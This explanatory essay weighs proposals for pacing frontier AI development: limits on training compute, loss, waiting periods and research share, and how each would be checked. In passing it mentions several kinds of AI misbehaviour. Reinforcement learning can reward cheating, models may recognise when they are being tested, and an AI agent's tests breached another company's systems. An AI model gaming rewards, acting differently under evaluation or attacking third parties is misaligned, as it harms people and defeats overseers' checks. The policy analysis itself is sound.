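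This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as New York's law does. An exemption is also risky, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. The charge of self-interest fits the plan's paperwork, which favours large companies, better than it fits a limit on the most capable models, which restricts the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up.

In September Sacks had said that the labs were free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system of government approval. He told CBS News in an interview that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

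Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to understand each new model. It works best for harms that a company could pay for, such as a breach at another firm. It is a weak deterrent against disasters that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody able to sue.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is just as suspicious of Amodei but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Karpf agrees that a race for profit makes harm more likely, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Karpf sees this as a reason not to let the industry police itself. The industry still largely polices itself because neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

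### Could society adapt instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised the 2023 letter in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani developed an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions, and they think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

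The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for the value of better defences. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its tests were the cause. Improving such defences would also help against careless developers and criminals, including those who ignored an agreement to slow down.

But their argument is weaker for dangers like the breach, because an AI agent can attack other people's computers without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore gives less protection against such attacks than against, say, sudden mass unemployment. Defences also take time to build, which is why Altman cited society's need to strengthen them as a reason for slowing down. How much slowing is needed depends on whether defenders, who can also use the new models, improve faster than attackers.

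## What could a slowdown limit, and how would it be checked?

People who agree that AI development should slow down still have to decide what to limit. They could limit the compute that goes into training a model, the loss it may reach, how soon it may be used to help build the next one, or how much effort a company puts into making models more capable. A company could get around each of these limits in a different way.

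### Training compute

Existing laws impose duties based on training compute, but none caps it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, above which companies had to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, far above both thresholds, but neither rule would have stopped xAI from training it.

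Compute has a practical advantage over tests of ability. A developer can calculate it from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, so everyone can know before training starts whether the duties will apply.

Models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order would take about 4×10²⁴ by December 2026, less than half the EU's threshold. Their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months gives a range of 5×10²³ to 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP, but even at the slow end the compute required would still have fallen more than sixfold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then cover more developers, including many whose models were no more dangerous than ones already in wide use. The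 EU avoids part of this problem because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

Developers can also stay under a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by using more compute when the model answers, since that compute doesn't count as training. A hard cap would have the same gaps. If Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's training runs is right, a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

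### Loss

A limit on loss would cover improvements in pretraining methods, because a fall in loss counts the same whether it comes from more compute or a better design. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute.

Pachocki proposed such a limit when he published the losses of OpenAI's models. Developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70,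 compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, but he expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested.

That range is narrow. According to METR's trend line, OpenAI's published losses have fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, and at that rate they would pass through the range in about seven weeks. A tokenizer that split the test code into 5% fewer tokens would shift the loss by more than the width of the range. Developers would have to define the measurement very carefully before they could agree on a limit this precise.

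Pachocki names four difficulties with the idea, which Larsen and colleagues summarise:

- It is hard to compare losses across companies.
- A loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger that someone could test for and act on.
- The limit ignores progress outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so nobody can say how much room for improvement is left.

Davidmanheim's example of the comparison problem is that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the loss per token, so a naive common limit would stop Anthropic sooner. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one test collection for everyone. The test would have to measure loss per character, and its text would have to stay secret so that companies couldn't train on it. Larsen and colleagues also aren't very worried that loss isn't tied to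 particular dangers or that the lowest possible loss is unknown, because these problems make it hard to decide when to slow down, and they think the time is now. Someone who disagrees about the timing has more reason to worry, since a limit in the wrong place could delay useful models for nothing or come too late.

Progress outside pretraining is a more serious problem. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it doesn't show gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number by changing the training set-or test format, and a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The last concern is plausible because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, which can include cheating.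 A company that could no longer improve its base models might therefore end up with models that were equally capable but less trustworthy.

Ivanov found that open models kept improving about half as fast at a fixed loss, which implies that a limit on loss might at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that now take a year would take about 23 months, or 16 to 34 months across the confidence interval. Ivanov isn't sure this would hold once post-training became the main way to improve. Companies would move people and chips into post-training, which could speed it up, but post-training might stop producing gains without better base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Such an AI could probably build smarter ones without a lower loss.

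A company could also make its loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token with a Z zero probability, so its loss is infinite. A less extreme version would be enough to stay within a limit. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of e^−100, the average loss rises by 0.1. That would hide about eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

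An auditor would notice this trick by reading the training code, or could train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It would be harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or began training its models to predict several tokens at once, because either change could have a good technical reason and also raise the measured loss.

Pachocki didn't say who would judge compliance, but Larsen and colleagues still conclude that his limit would help as stated if a reasonable third party did. Their main reservation is the overhang of unused methods, and they would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on new methods.

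### Waiting periods

One provision of Amodei's proposed law would require a company that trains a model with significantly greater abilities to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to stop AI from improving AI faster than people can follow. Researchers could use the time to test the new model while work on the next one continued with older models.

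Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly short. He supposes that Claude is six generations away from a critical level of ability. Even if each wait held everything up for the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter still, because research doesn't stop during a wait. Suppose the new model would let a company do research s times as fast as its old one. If the company waits W days, it does W days' worth of work at the old speed when it could have done W × s. It then catches up at the new speed, so the wait costs

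delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 42-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 times as fast | 0.8 days | 2.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 14 days | 20 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9.3 days | 28 days | 40 days |

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model this postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. The same formula helps explain why the effect is so small. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, a 42-day delay postpones progress by 2.4 days. Anthropic's researchers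 still have their current models, and can use the chips that would have run the pretraining for other experiments. They can also apply what they learn in those six weeks to the later run, so the new model will probably be better than it would have been in November.

Delaying training to improve security first is still worthwhile, because attackers can't steal a model that doesn't exist yet. But the delay gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare for dangerous AI.

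A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. If each of six AI models made research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, six 60-day waits would delay research by 120 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets a similar result from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed forecasting model. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts come from the same model, so they aren't independent, and Lifland's allow for a wide range of outcomes. They do suggest that the current proposal won't provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped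 for.

Lifland's figures also assume that the wait covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" abilities, so a company could release many upgrades, each too small to count as significant. It could also use the new model for safety research whose results help with the next model.

Checking the start date is easier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a hash of each version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from all the model's parameters. Changing any parameter changes the hash, so the company couldn't file an early version and then use a later one. The company could use the filed version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. It could keep training the model in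 the meantime, because blocking further training would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor would also need records of use to check that nobody used a version too early, since the hash shows only when the version existed.

### Research effort

A rule could also limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, including who started it, what code and data it used, and whether the results feed into training. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company would publish the totals, for example every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them.

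In their invented example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Safety research and the programs that check for misuse both get almost three times as much compute as before. The company would keep some of the value of its chips, because customers would benefit from the extra capacity. In a post of the same name, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up something more lasting.

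A cap on a *share* of compute also gets weaker as the company buys more chips. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of the company's compute reduces it by a factor of 4.3, but if total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, capabilities research would be back to its original amount of compute in about 19 months.

The main loophole in a cap on capabilities research is that much research helps with both safety and capabilities, and a company would want to label it as safety. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, but admit that there are many edge cases. They also want companies to publish descriptions of about 30 projects not labeled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute outside capabilities research was mislabeled, a sample of 30 would miss all of it only 4% of the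 time. If 2% was mislabeled, the sample would miss all of it 55% of the time. Sampling a mislabeled project also wouldn't expose it if the company's description was misleading.

Companies could also run forbidden work on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme wouldn't hold up against determined cheating, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reported using 15% might really be using 21%.

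Limiting new training methods directly would be harder, because nobody can count ideas. Regulators could instead restrict the experiments that test them. Small experiments would still escape the restrictions, and these can produce important methods, as when the transformer came from runs on no more than 64 chips. But researchers need larger runs to find out which ideas keep working at scale, so limiting those runs could still slow progress.

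Anthropic has begun to publish some of the information such rules would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. That share doesn't measure how much faster research is progressing. It could rise with little effect on speed if Claude took over work that had never delayed research, and one important idea from Claude could speed up research while barely changing the share.

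METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, though it says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

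### Who would check, and who would enforce it?

Much of what an inspector needs to see is inside the company:

| Limit | What an inspector would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip logs, or a data centre's size and power use | The company splits the work or copies a larger model |
| Loss | The base model, its training code and a secret test | The company makes the loss look worse |
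| Waiting period | Hashes and records of every use | A small upgrade falls outside the rule |
| Research effort | Logs of all jobs, with their code and data | Capabilities work has a safety label |

This is why Amodei wants evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the labs' White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. Evaluators could notice what a company's reports leave out, such as a team that has quietly started using a new model. But Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily and can decide what they publish. Lifland supports requiring evaluators by law.

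Someone also has to decide when a limit may be lifted. Pachocki's milestone, for example, requires a judgement that people can monitor models well enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone can make this kind of judgement reliably, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. With so much money at stake, auditors might accept weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. A fixed number of days or a fixed share of compute is cruder but leaves less room for dispute.

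Companies that agree on a common limit are more exposed to antitrust law than a company that sets and publishes its own. The subscribers' lawsuit of September alleges such an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually, but a company can more easily abandon a limit it set alone, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Competitors who exchange detailed figures on their research could also face antitrust questions, though an auditor who collected the figures and published only totals would reduce that risk.

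Dean and Larsen would put the compute figures in the safety framework that California already requires, then move them to financial disclosures, where a false statement has more serious consequences. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points.

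None of this would bind Chinese companies. The United States and China are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't let either country verify that the other was keeping to a limit. Satellites can find large data centres and give some idea of their power use, so each country could partly check the other's computing capacity. Neither could use satellites to learn a model's loss or whether the model was already helping to build the next one.

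*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Lifland doesn't think this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.
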